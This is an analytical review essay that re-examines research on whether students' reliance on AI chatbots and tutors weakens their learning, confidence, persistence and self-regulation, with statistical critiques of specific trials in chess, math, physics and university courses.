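Students who delegated the work to ChatGPT handed in by far the best essays but showed no benefit a week later. This is what one would expect if the harm comes from not attempting the essay themselves, since ChatGPT replied equally fast to everyone. But students chose how to use it, and those who delegated may have cared less about the topic from the start. If about half of the 211 students could use AI and 70% of those did, the 9% of users who delegated were only about seven people. The fall in their essay scores was still statistically significant, but their result on the later test could easily be due to chance.

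Seven students are too few to show whether those who delegate are also overconfident. The average student in this experiment used AI for an explanation and then wrote much or all of the essay, so most of them made some attempt themselves. The results show that access to an instant chatbot need not produce false confidence, but they do not rule it out for students who ask for a finished essay and read it through.

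Yong, Estey and Nacenta (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support*. They recruited 12 students from a second-year course on algorithms and data structures. Each student attended three sessions, one with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, one with a human tutor and one with a website that animates algorithms step by step. In each session, the student watched a video lecture, tried to program the algorithm and took a quiz without help. Before and after, the students filled in a questionnaire on self-efficacy, their belief in their own ability.

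| Support | Rise in self-efficacy (133-point scale) | Quiz score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Animation | 10.5 | 5.4 |
| Chatbot | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Human tutor | 6.5 | 5.6 |

Students learned least with the chatbot, but the animations raised their confidence most. Yong and colleagues call it alarming that the chatbot raised confidence more than the tutor and taught less. The evidence for lower learning is fairly strong for such a small study, with a 97% probability that quiz scores were lower with the chatbot than with the tutor. The difference in confidence is only 2.3 points on a scale of 133, and Yong and colleagues treat the 82% probability that it is real as inconclusive.

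Students can become overconfident without feeling more confident, however. If they learn less with a chatbot than with a tutor but feel just as capable, their confidence is less justified. The result can therefore still be read as a warning, even if the 2.3 points are noise.

It is harder to attribute the problem to the chatbot's answers. Three of the 12 students never used the chatbot, and the others used it 28 times in all, 11 times about syntax and only four times to understand the algorithm. Students who used it more gained less confidence. The heaviest user, who ended up asking for an entire function, apologized to the experimenter, accurately saying, "I'm doing no learning". The speed of feedback is not a good explanation either, because in all three sessions students could run their code against ready-made tests and see immediately whether it worked.

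Researchers at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea found a clearer gap between students' perceptions and their performance in a study of 88 university students, according to Asia Research News' *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning*. They divided a study session into understanding the concepts, solving problems and reviewing the results, and randomly assigned students to use GPT-4o at different stages. Among students who used it to solve problems, those who usually relied on AI heavily tended to score lower on a later test. Heavily reliant students were also more satisfied and felt they had learned more.

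This closely matches the reviews' claim, but the experimenters did not control how much students usually relied on AI. Weaker students may rely on it more, and people who like AI may rate any session with it favorably. Perceived learning is also a general impression, so it cannot be subtracted from a test score to show how overconfident someone was.

The randomized comparison had a different outcome. Students who used AI to solve problems did better on the later test than students who used it only to understand the concepts. The researchers attribute this to hints and summaries that spared students unnecessary effort. If so, the AI assisted students' attempts more than it replaced them. The result doesn't fit the view that AI is harmless for explanations but harmful for exercises.

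### Speed or the missing attempt

None of this evidence shows that the speed of feedback itself makes students overconfident. Immediate feedback on students' own work sometimes teaches them less than delayed feedback and sometimes more, and being told an answer is wrong is a reason to lower one's confidence whether it comes early or late. A more likely cause is seeing the answer without first attempting the problem. Students who do this have no evidence of what they can do, and they judge their knowledge with the answer in front of them, the situation in which Koriat and Bjork found people overconfident.

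None of these studies has shown that getting answers on request from a chatbot leads students to overestimate how they would score without it. Fernandes and colleagues found that participants were equally overconfident with and without AI, and the students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment underestimated themselves. The evidence that delegating leaves students with less knowledge is stronger than the evidence that it gives them false confidence.

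Fast answers may still do harm indirectly, by making students less inclined to try a problem themselves first. If a chatbot took a day to reply, Ruth would probably try to write the function herself in the meantime. So fast answers and skipped attempts tend to occur together in ordinary use, and only an experiment can separate their effects.

Such an experiment needs four groups of students, all learning to write the same ten short functions. Two groups would write each function themselves before seeing a correct version with an explanation, and would learn whether their own had worked. The other two would see the correct version without trying to write the function first. Within each pair, one group would see it immediately and the other a day later, with other work in between to keep students from attempting the functions on their own. All four groups would spend the same total time on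 the material and take an unaided test at the same interval after last seeing the answers.

Each student would predict her test score twice, once with the last answer still on the screen and once just before the test. Her overconfidence would be the amount by which the second prediction exceeds her actual score. If the speed of feedback causes overconfidence, both immediate groups will be more overconfident than both delayed groups. If the lack of an attempt causes it, both groups that never tried will be more overconfident than both groups that did. If only the combination causes it, the group that got immediate answers without trying will be more overconfident than the other three. A drop between a student's two predictions would suggest that having the answer in view had inflated the first.

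A fifth group could write the functions without being told whether they worked, which would show whether attempting the task or getting feedback limits confidence.

The experiment would be large but feasible. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, the errors in people's predictions had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. With that much variation, about 230 students across the four main groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in bias between students who tried first and students who did not. Testing whether speed matters more for students who never tried would require about four times as many students, because it compares one difference with another.

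## Does reliance on AI reduce self-regulation?

Students who use AI can score lower on tests taken without it simply because they have practiced less, even if they regulate their learning as well as before. Most researchers have recorded only scores, but to find out whether reliance on AI weakens self-regulation, they need to record whether students plan, compare their work with the instructions, ask for help when they need it, and keep going when they are stuck.

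### Traces of planning and checking

Fan and colleagues (2025), whose term "metacognitive laziness" has spread widely, came closest to observing self-regulation as it happened. They had 117 university students spend two hours reading and writing an essay in English, their second language, about education in 2035. The students then had an hour to revise it. For the revision, the researchers randomly assigned 35 students to use ChatGPT, 25 to chat live with an academic writing teacher, and 27 to use checklist tools that commented on grammar, style, originality and structure. The other 30 worked alone.

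The software logged page views, clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes, and the researchers coded these as steps of self-regulated learning. For example, opening the scoring rubric and scrolling through it counted as orientation. They also coded planning, monitoring and evaluation.

Students with ChatGPT improved their essays by about two points more than students in any other group. But on tests taken within a day of the session, the four groups did not differ reliably in what they had learned about AI in education, or in how well they answered questions about AI in healthcare.

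The evidence for laziness in the logs is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. While revising, students with ChatGPT planned and monitored about as often as students who worked alone, and they went back to the instructions and rubric more often. The evidence for laziness is mainly the order of the steps. Students with ChatGPT tended to move back and forth between the chatbot, their draft and evaluation, whereas students working alone moved between their draft, the reading materials and the instructions. Fan and colleagues highlighted any difference of more than 10% in how likely one step was to follow another, which is a cut-off rather than a test of significance. One of these differences favored the students with ChatGPT, who more often planned before they read.

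The coding could also miss regulation in the chat, because it put every exchange with the chatbot in a category called "other". A student who asked ChatGPT whether her conclusion met the rubric was evaluating her essay, but her question would have been coded only as "other". The opposite error is also possible, since a student who opened the rubric just to paste it into the chat would have counted as orienting herself.

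Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness. The commentary *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness* (2026) welcomes the concept but doubts the experiment. That assessment seems about right. Yan and colleagues are less careful, citing the study by Fan and colleagues as an indication that frequent use of AI can foster metacognitive laziness and that handing over planning and evaluation can stunt intrinsic motivation. But the students in that study had used ChatGPT for one hour, and the four groups reported similar intrinsic motivation.

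### Asking for help

Good self-regulation includes asking for help at the right time. Poulidis and colleagues (2025) recorded when learners asked for help in a 12-week chess program. *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) describes the participants as 216 chess club members. All had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They practiced at home against a chess engine set to their level, with small payments as an incentive.

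The project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, explains how the two randomly assigned groups differed. Both groups saw an alert when a position contained an important opportunity. After the player moved, the program either confirmed that she had found the best move or showed her the one she had missed and explained why it mattered. Only one group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

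*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the study's researchers, reports that players with a button for AI help asked for it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by week 12. Their play without help improved by 30% over the program, compared with 64% for players without the button. They also completed 24% fewer training games.

Playing fewer games can explain only part of the difference in improvement. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, players with the button would have improved by 0.76 × 64, or about 49%. They improved by 30%, so they must also have learned less from each game. Asking for help did harm when the position was hard for the player but within their ability, and made little difference when it was trivial or hopeless. Players chose when to ask, so this comparison is less reliable than the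 one between the groups.

The players knew that they were relying on the button too much. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* quotes one who told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." In Nelson and Narens's terms, the players could monitor their learning but failed to control it. They are an important exception to the reviews' claim that false confidence partly explains weaker self-regulation, because they relied on AI more and more even though they understood what it was doing for them, at least by the time the researchers asked.

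The platform's leaderboard may have encouraged players to click the button. It ranked them on engagement and performance, so if winning training games improved a player's rank, clicking brought an immediate reward. Many online courses have similar points and rankings, but a student revising alone with a chatbot does not. Glessmer also notes that both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part, so the button made the program much less useful but did not cancel its benefit.

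Outside experiments, chess players also ask for feedback at the wrong times. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* analyzed data on 52,000 players on a large online platform. Players were far more likely to ask the AI for feedback after doing well than after doing badly, even though feedback on failures was associated with better later play and feedback on successes with worse. These players used help poorly, but the data do not show that AI caused this, since people may also prefer to review their victories with a human coach.

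### Giving up

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured persistence by whether people skipped a problem. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments. Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the others worked alone. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve without help. The session took about 15 minutes.

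| Last three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove those who could not do fractions, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test given before the AI was available. The difference in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

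If we leave out the flawed experiment and average the other two, giving more weight to the more precise one, the effect on skipping is about 0.17 SD, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.32. People probably give up a little more after using AI, but the abstract's claim that they are "more likely to give up" across a variety of tasks sounds stronger than this evidence.

Skipping a problem probably depends on ability as well as motivation, although Liu, Christian and colleagues treat it as a measure of motivation alone because wrong answers carried no penalty. Someone who doesn't know how to multiply two fractions is more likely to skip the problem than someone who only has to make the effort. The group without AI had just solved 11 or 12 fraction problems by themselves and had seen the correct solution after each mistake, so they may have skipped less because they had become better at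 fractions.

One critic, whose objection appears in the comments on Glessmer's article, argues that participants skipped because of how they were paid. They earned the same amount however long they took and however they answered, so skipping was the quickest way to finish. But the group without AI had the same incentive and skipped less. It is harder to answer the critic's other point, that people may well have felt annoyed when the researchers encouraged them to use AI and then took it away. In the second experiment, the researchers also gave the group without AI a sidebar and removed it at the same moment, but it contained only solutions those people had already seen, so they lost little.

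How people used the AI appears to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they mainly got answers from it, 27% used it for hints or clarification, and 12% did not use it. Those who mainly got answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who used it for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, similar to the people who had no AI.

The 12% who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without AI. Neither group had any help from AI, so the difference must come from the kind of person who ignores an available chatbot. Similar scores on the three easy problems at the start were evidently not enough to make the groups comparable. People who ask for hints may likewise be more diligent to begin with, so the study doesn't establish that answers do harm and hints do not.

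Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that people who never work alone don't learn what they can do, and so give up too early. This would be a failure of monitoring, but the opposite of false confidence, because these people would underestimate themselves. The researchers did not ask participants how confident they were, so this explanation is still a guess.

### When the prompts stop

In the experiments so far, AI supplied answers, but Darvishi and colleagues (2024) studied a pre-ChatGPT tool that supplied reminders. As Hedrih (2024) describes in *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it*, students in ten university courses in 2020 reviewed study materials written by their classmates. An AI checked each review and prompted the student to improve it if it was lacking. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided the students into four groups. One kept the prompts, one lost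 them, one got a checklist for monitoring their own work instead, and one had both. Over the next four weeks, 1,625 students wrote 11,243 reviews.

Students who lost the prompts wrote worse reviews than those who kept them. The system flagged their reviews for revision more often, and the reviews were shorter, less relevant and more like the student's own earlier ones. The checklist did not make up for losing the prompts, although Hedrih implies in the opening summary that it did. Students who had both the prompts and the checklist did not do significantly better than those who had only the prompts.

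The headline on Hedrih's article overstates the evidence. Every student had the AI for the first four weeks, so the students who then lost the prompts may have been reviewing just as they would have if they had never used it. The experiment shows that four weeks of prompts did not teach students to prompt themselves, but it does not show that the prompts weakened a skill they had before. The students without prompts also spent about as long on each review as the others, so they do not seem to have given up.

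In part, the study compared how students performed with the tool and without it. The AI looked for weaknesses in a review and asked the student to correct them, and the researchers then judged quality partly by whether the system flagged the review. To test fairly whether students had learned to check their own reviews, the researchers would have needed to remove the prompts from everyone at the end, including the group that had kept them for eight weeks.

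Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 Turkish high school students a math practice tool based on GPT-4, then tested them without it and compared them with a group that never used AI. One version of the tool worked like an ordinary chatbot, and another guided students with hints. Practice scores rose by 127% with the guided version, but students who used it did about as well on the exam as those without AI. Exam scores fell by 17% with the ordinary version. Ramirez (2026), in *GPT-4 Made Students 127% Better at Homework and 17% Worse at Math*, combines the 127% and 17% figures although they come from different versions.

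The exam scores are weak evidence about self-regulation. Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024) attributes the drop in scores to students copying answers and engaging less with the material, which means they practiced less.

According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students with the ordinary chatbot felt that they had learned as much as those without AI, though they did worse on the exam. Students with the guided version thought they had done significantly better than those without AI, but they had only done equally well. These results support the reviews' claim of false confidence better than the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, in which AI users learned more than other students but did not feel they knew more.

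The guided version, which held answers back, also inflated students' opinion of their performance, so getting answers on request may not be the only cause. Perhaps students remembered how well the practice had gone and credited themselves. Because they gave impressions rather than predicted scores, we can tell which group rated itself more favorably relative to its results, but not how many points anyone was off by. A student who wrongly believes she has kept up has little reason to study more, but the researchers did not observe whether such students studied less at home.

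### Whole courses

Self-regulation is easier to observe in a university course, because students decide for themselves when to log in, what to read and whom to ask. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report on a trial at the University of Maryland with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the fall of 2025. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their course pages. It ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected.

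In sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. They viewed fewer pages on the course site (−0.37 SD), were active on fewer days (−0.51 SD) and participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes (−0.90 SD). The estimated drop in grades was larger for students whose parents had not been to college.

These would be very large effects for any change to a course. Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement* (2026) that the assistant could hardly have caused them, because so few students used it. Only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. Most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses.

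His argument is easy to check. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, the average effect on users would have to be:

effect on users' grades = −0.37 / 0.15 ≈ −2.5 SD

effect on users' participation = −0.90 / 0.15 = −6 SD

Bartanen is right that use of the assistant cannot explain the results. An effect of −2.5 SD would move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, often after one session with a chatbot, and an effect of −6 SD is absurd. The share of users may have been somewhat higher in the courses that the 0.37 comes from, but even if it were double, these effects would not be believable.

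The assistant might have affected students who never opened it. Liu, Sweet and colleagues point to the wider AI environment at the university. Students may have taken an assistant on the course page as a sign that AI was welcome, and done their assignments with ChatGPT instead. Their homework scores should then have gone up, as practice scores did in Turkey, but the effects on homework here were zero or negative. Instructors may also have taught differently because they expected the assistant to answer questions, which would be an effect of the trial but not of students' reliance on AI.

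Chance is the simplest explanation. Although 2,379 students took part, the researchers randomized only 30 instructors, and all the students of a strict grader get lower grades together. Suppose that instructors' average grades vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, measured on the scale of individual students' grades. With 15 instructors in each group, the difference between the groups then has a standard error of:

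0.4 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.15

A difference of 0.3 SD would then arise by chance about one time in 20, even without AI. Comparing instructors who teach the same course removes some of this variation but leaves fewer instructors to compare. Across all the courses, the estimated effect on grades was −0.29 SD, which was significant only at the loose threshold of P < 0.10. The abstract of the October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger figure, 0.37.

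Participation depends even more on the instructor. If one instructor sets a quiz on the course site every week and another gives quizzes on paper, their students will differ enormously in recorded participation, whatever their study habits. A drop of 0.90 SD may therefore reflect how 30 instructors run their courses more than how 2,379 students regulate their learning. Data on the same instructors from earlier semesters would help settle this.

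The trial also recorded what users asked for, and these data do not depend on the comparison between instructors. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Only two of the instructors finished the semester with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer, so for most students it provided answers by default.

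Barshay (2026) writes in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 of its students. The trial gave the university good evidence that few students would use the assistant, but poor evidence that it would harm them.

Other trials have found smaller effects, in both directions. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, a similar assistant in a marketing course made no significant difference to students' performance, interest or belief in their own ability. *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026) found that when an econometrics teacher in Chile encouraged students to use a course assistant, they said they used it more but did no better on the midterm. Low use is also common. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, describes two trials of an AI reading program in which nearly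 half of the elementary students who were supposed to use it on their own never did, although the school had set aside time for it.

The largest of these trials suggests that the effect on engagement depends on the tool. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, randomly assigned chatbots to 2,440 secondary students. A generic chatbot lowered the share of students who completed a module by 5.0 percentage points, while one tailored to the curriculum raised it by 9.7 points. Completing a module is a rough sign of persistence, so this mixed result does not fit the idea that AI reduces self-regulation in general.

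One trial contradicts the chess result. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam that paid them for doing well. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after a period of reading on their own, and some could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD without reducing the effort students put into reading, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to wait. Unrestricted access to help may do little harm in a short study period before an exam. The chess players, by contrast, had 12 weeks to form a habit, and they started with about five requests per game.

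### Months and years

If reliance builds up gradually, short experiments will miss most of the harm. Nearly all of the randomized evidence covers hours or weeks.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Time with AI | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Planning, monitoring and evaluation, from logs | 1 hour | Within a day |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues | Problems solved and skipped | About 10 minutes | Immediately afterwards |
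| Bastani and colleagues | Exam scores and perceived learning | Math practice sessions | Exam after practice |
| Darvishi and colleagues | Quality of reviews | 4 or 8 weeks | Up to 4 weeks after removal |
| Poulidis and colleagues | Requests for help, games played, skill | 12 weeks | Some weeks after training |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | Grades, activity on the course site, requests | 1 semester | End of the semester |

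Poulidis and colleagues tested their players again some weeks after the training and still found a gap, so it was not just a reaction to losing the button. In *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, Barcaui gave students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic with or without ChatGPT. Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests* that those who had used it remembered less. That is a lasting effect on knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the students also planned or monitored their learning differently.

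The longest study was in China, where researchers from Sweden and Hong Kong followed 26,811 secondary students for 30 months. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had dropped by 20%. Entrance exam scores fell by 18 to 24%, though the full drop took about two years to appear.

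These students chose for themselves when to start using AI. The researchers compared the change in each student's results after starting with the change among students who had not yet started, and they relied on students to report when they started. If students tend to take up AI when they are losing interest in school, their exam scores would have fallen anyway. The delayed drop in entrance exam scores could mean that harm accumulates, as the loss view predicts, or only that these exams test several years of work, so a few bad months take time to affect scores.

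Long-term use of AI does not always harm learning. *One Click Away* reports on a two-year randomized trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students used an AI tutor that coached them without giving answers. Their math scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. However, the students used the tutor in scheduled sessions at school, so they had less to regulate themselves.

### Is less effort sometimes sensible?

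Much of the evidence also fits Tankelevitch and colleagues' suggestion that people who put less effort into a task may be sensibly using it elsewhere. Participants who earn a flat fee for solving fraction problems they will never need again have good reason to skip the hard ones. Fan and colleagues' students had an hour to improve an essay, and the chatbot was the best way to do it. A Maryland student who asks the assistant for a deadline loses nothing, though her record shows one fewer page view.

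The chess results are much harder to explain this way. The players had joined a club to get better at chess, they knew that the button slowed them down, and they pressed it more each week. When the researchers asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the players with the button chose training with no tips at all, making it the most popular answer in that group. Someone who allocates effort sensibly has no reason to want the button removed, since she can choose not to press it. But training with no tips would also remove the alerts, so some of the players may have been tired of the whole system.

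In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model a junior researcher who can choose between a quick project and a longer one with a bigger reward. Although an extra option ordinarily cannot leave a person worse off, AI can if the immediate reward is tempting and resisting it takes effort. This can happen even if she never uses AI, because she has to keep resisting. AI can also make her switch to the quick project. Under some conditions, however, it leads her to acquire more skill.

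The Chinese exam scores pose a different problem for the sensible reading. If they reflect an effect of AI, students saved 19 minutes per assignment and lost about a fifth of their score on exams that matter a great deal to them. Few would knowingly accept that exchange, but they may not have known they were making it. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports the researchers' suggestion that AI gives students a deceptive sense of fluency, and the Turkish students did believe they had learned as much as their classmates. Unlike the chess players, who had the right belief but could not act on it, a student in that position may divide her time sensibly given what she believes and still do badly because the belief is wrong.

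How much time students keep putting in may matter most. AI users in the Chinese data who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores, according to a passage quoted in *AI's learning penalty is avoidable* (Miller, 2026). Miller concludes that students who kept up their own earlier hours did not see a drop, which is a slightly different comparison. These students had not been stronger than the others beforehand, but they may have been more determined, which would raise exam scores with or without AI.

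Time is also a poor measure of effort. A chess player with the button can spend a whole game letting the engine find every difficult move. Ruth could spend the full 64 minutes on an assignment mostly waiting for the chatbot to fix the next error.

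## Are slower or less confident learners affected more?

Žnidarič and colleagues, following Goyal, wrote that the harm is greater among slower or less confident learners. Researchers have rarely tested this directly. Most studies compare students with high and low grades, and a few compare people by confidence or by how well they manage their own study. A student can be weak in one of these traits and strong in another.

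### Four traits that can come apart

An instant answer from a chatbot saves a slow student more time than it saves her classmates, so she has more reason to ask for one, especially the night before a deadline. But some students are slow because they check everything, and they may catch more of the chatbot's errors than faster classmates do.

Students with low prior achievement have the most to gain from a good explanation but are the least able to recognize a bad one. Correct answers from the AI may be more dangerous for them than wrong ones, because they can then hand in work well beyond what they could do alone, and neither they nor their teachers see how far behind they are.

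A student with low self-confidence may defer to the chatbot even when she is right. But her confidence can also rise further than a confident classmate's before it becomes false. Suppose she expects to get 40% on an unaided test and would actually get 55%. If working with a chatbot raises her expectation by 15 points without changing her score, her prediction becomes accurate. The same rise in a classmate who expects 70% and would get 60% would increase his overestimate from 10 points to 25.

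Students with weak self-regulation are unlikely to check what a chatbot gives them, though a tool that sets a schedule or asks what they have tried may partly compensate. But students who never checked their work before can't start checking it less, so the largest declines in checking may appear among students who used to regulate themselves well.

Slower learners and less confident learners overlap only partly. In *The Widening Gap* (2024), Prather, Reeves and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between course grades and self-efficacy among 21 novice programmers, so each accounted for about 30% of the variation in the other. Writers often treat the traits as one. Tankelevitch and colleagues quote Prather and Reeves's conclusion that "underprepared, unconfident, and underperforming students" seem to benefit least from AI tools, but a student can fit one of those descriptions without fitting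 the others.

### Two trials in high-school physics

The most direct evidence on prior achievement comes from *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which reports two five-week randomized trials at a high school in southwest China. In both, the researchers divided students into thirds by their score on the previous physics exam and estimated the effects for each third.

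The first trial had 121 students with complete data. Teachers required all of them to mark and submit the mistakes in their daily homework, though not everyone did. Two and seven days later, one group got the same problems back on paper, with AI-written hints in one booklet and the workbook's answers in another. The hints were encouraging and pointed towards a method, but gave no formulas or final answers. Students were told to try each problem first, then read the hint, and look at the answer only as a last resort. Another group got the problems and the workbook's answers without hints, and a control group got nothing back. Dai and colleagues describe this use as compulsory, since students were supposed to submit every mistake and the system determined what they received.

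The AI hints raised the exam scores of the bottom third of students by 0.673 SD. They had no significant effect on the exam scores of the top third, but these students' scores on a self-regulated learning questionnaire fell by 0.477 SD compared with the control group.

In the second trial, 266 students decided when to ask for help. One group could name a problem or topic and choose a hint, an explanation of the concept or more practice problems, which arrived on paper the next day. Exam scores in the top third rose by 0.378 SD. In the bottom third, scores did not change significantly, but autonomy fell by 0.383 SD. Dai and colleagues measured autonomy with a broader questionnaire about taking charge of one's own learning, and on the questions closest to self-regulation, it fell by 0.549 SD.

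At face value, low achievers gained when the system chose the help for them, and high achievers gained when they chose it themselves. This may be because the two groups used the help differently. In interviews, five of the six students from the lower two thirds admitted that they had only glanced at the materials or looked over the problems without trying them. High achievers worked through the hints, and some made their own notebooks from them. One low achiever knew that it was important to review mistakes but seldom did, because it was hard to organize. With a system that returns each mistake twice, she doesn't have to organize the review herself.

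The AI may have had little to do with this. In the bottom third, students who got the workbook answers without hints improved by 0.743 SD, slightly more than those with the hints, although this result just missed significance. Both groups had two more chances to solve problems they had got wrong, and these extra attempts may explain the improvement. The workbook answers also lowered self-regulation in the top third by 0.973 SD, about twice the drop with AI hints. If these losses are real, they probably occurred because a system chose what students reviewed. A strong student who used to plan her own revision could truthfully report that she now plans less of it.

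In the middle third, workbook answers lowered exam scores by 0.539 SD, while AI hints raised them by 0.101 SD. The difference between the two effects was significant.

The fall in autonomy is harder to explain by reliance on AI. Only 48% of the students who could choose their help asked for any, and the bottom third submitted the fewest requests, an average of 4.4 in five weeks compared with 9.0 in the middle third. Receiving a few sheets of paper seems unlikely to have made these students dependent. Perhaps they rated their study habits lower because they had been offered help and had not used it. The help also arrived a day or more later, so these results are not evidence of what immediate feedback does.

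### Why one significant result does not show a difference

Dai and colleagues found significant effects in some thirds and not in others, but this does not show that the thirds responded differently. Suppose a chatbot lowers test scores by 8 points among slow students and by 5 points among fast ones, and each estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points. The 8-point drop is 2.3 standard errors from zero, which is significant at the usual threshold, while the 5-point drop is only 1.4 and is not significant. A researcher might then report that the chatbot harms slow students but not fast ones, even though the two estimates differ by only 3 points.

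But the two drops differ by only 3 points, and the difference is less certain than either drop, because errors in both estimates affect it:

standard error of the difference = √(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9

A difference of 3 points is 0.6 standard errors from zero. If the chatbot harmed both groups equally, a difference at least this large would appear by chance more than half the time.

The same calculation works for the physics trials because Dai and colleagues give a standard error for each estimate. The table compares the top and bottom thirds on the four main results, in standard deviations.

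| Help and outcome | Top third | Bottom third | Difference | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory AI hints, exam score | +0.107 | **+0.673** | −0.57 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Compulsory AI hints, self-regulation | **−0.477** | −0.312 | −0.17 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Help on request, exam score | **+0.378** | −0.196 | +0.57 | 0.22 | 0.008 |
| Help on request, autonomy | −0.117 | **−0.383** | +0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

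Each row has one significant result, shown in bold, but the two groups clearly differ only in the third row. High achievers seem to have learned more than low achievers from help they could request. There is no good evidence that AI hints harmed self-regulation more in strong students than in weak ones, or that help on request harmed autonomy more in weak students than in strong ones.

Even these p-values are rough, because the groups were small. Each third of the first trial had 10 to 17 students per group, and the gain of 0.673 SD comes from comparing 13 students with 10. Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. In this comparison, an estimated effect had to be larger than about 0.6 SD to be significant, so if the true effect were 0.3 SD, the trial could have detected it only if the estimate was at least twice as large.

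Dai and colleagues also tested many effects, with 36 estimates for separate thirds in their tables. Seven were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about two. Some of the seven are therefore probably real, but nobody can tell which without a larger trial.

Comparing the two trials also tests whether control matters. In the bottom third, the effect on exam scores was 0.87 SD better with compulsory hints than with help on request (standard error 0.34), which is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01). In the top third, the effect was 0.27 SD better with help on request (standard error 0.29), which could easily be chance. Low achievers may well need someone else to decide when they review their mistakes. But the trials took place in different semesters, and only the compulsory version brought every mistake back twice, so something other than control may explain the difference.

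Another group in the second trial shared control with the system. Students reported a problem, and the system chose what kind of help to send. Shared control raised the top third's exam scores by 0.309 SD, almost as much as the 0.378 SD with full control, but only the effect of full control was significant. Dai and colleagues therefore consider shared control less effective, but a significant effect in one group and not in the other does not show that the two effects differ.

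### Novice programmers

Prather and colleagues watched weaker students use AI. Their 21 participants were taking an introductory course at a small American university, and their professor had taught it with AI tools since the first day. Each had 35 minutes to write a program that reads a list of numbers and reports whether more of them are positive or negative. They could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. They thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

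Ten students showed at least one metacognitive difficulty, such as misunderstanding the problem, skipping planning, or being behind in the course without realizing it. Some of these difficulties had already appeared in a study without AI. Others were new, and most of those came from Copilot interrupting or misleading students. Students with lower grades tended to have more of the new difficulties (r = −0.503). With only 21 students, the 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to −0.09, so the relationship could be anywhere from strong to almost absent.

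Prather and colleagues also report that students with difficulties accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 24.5% among the others. These figures seem to be mistaken, because they match the individual students' data only if the one student who failed to finish, and who had five difficulties, counts as having none. With that student in the right group, the averages are 32.5% and 25.1%, and a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

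Acceptance rate is a poor measure of overreliance. One student accepted a third of Copilot's suggestions and finished in five minutes. This student had already named the right variables and read each suggestion carefully before accepting it. Another accepted only 22% but spent most of the session on the wrong problem, counting odd and even numbers, while Copilot filled in the code for it.

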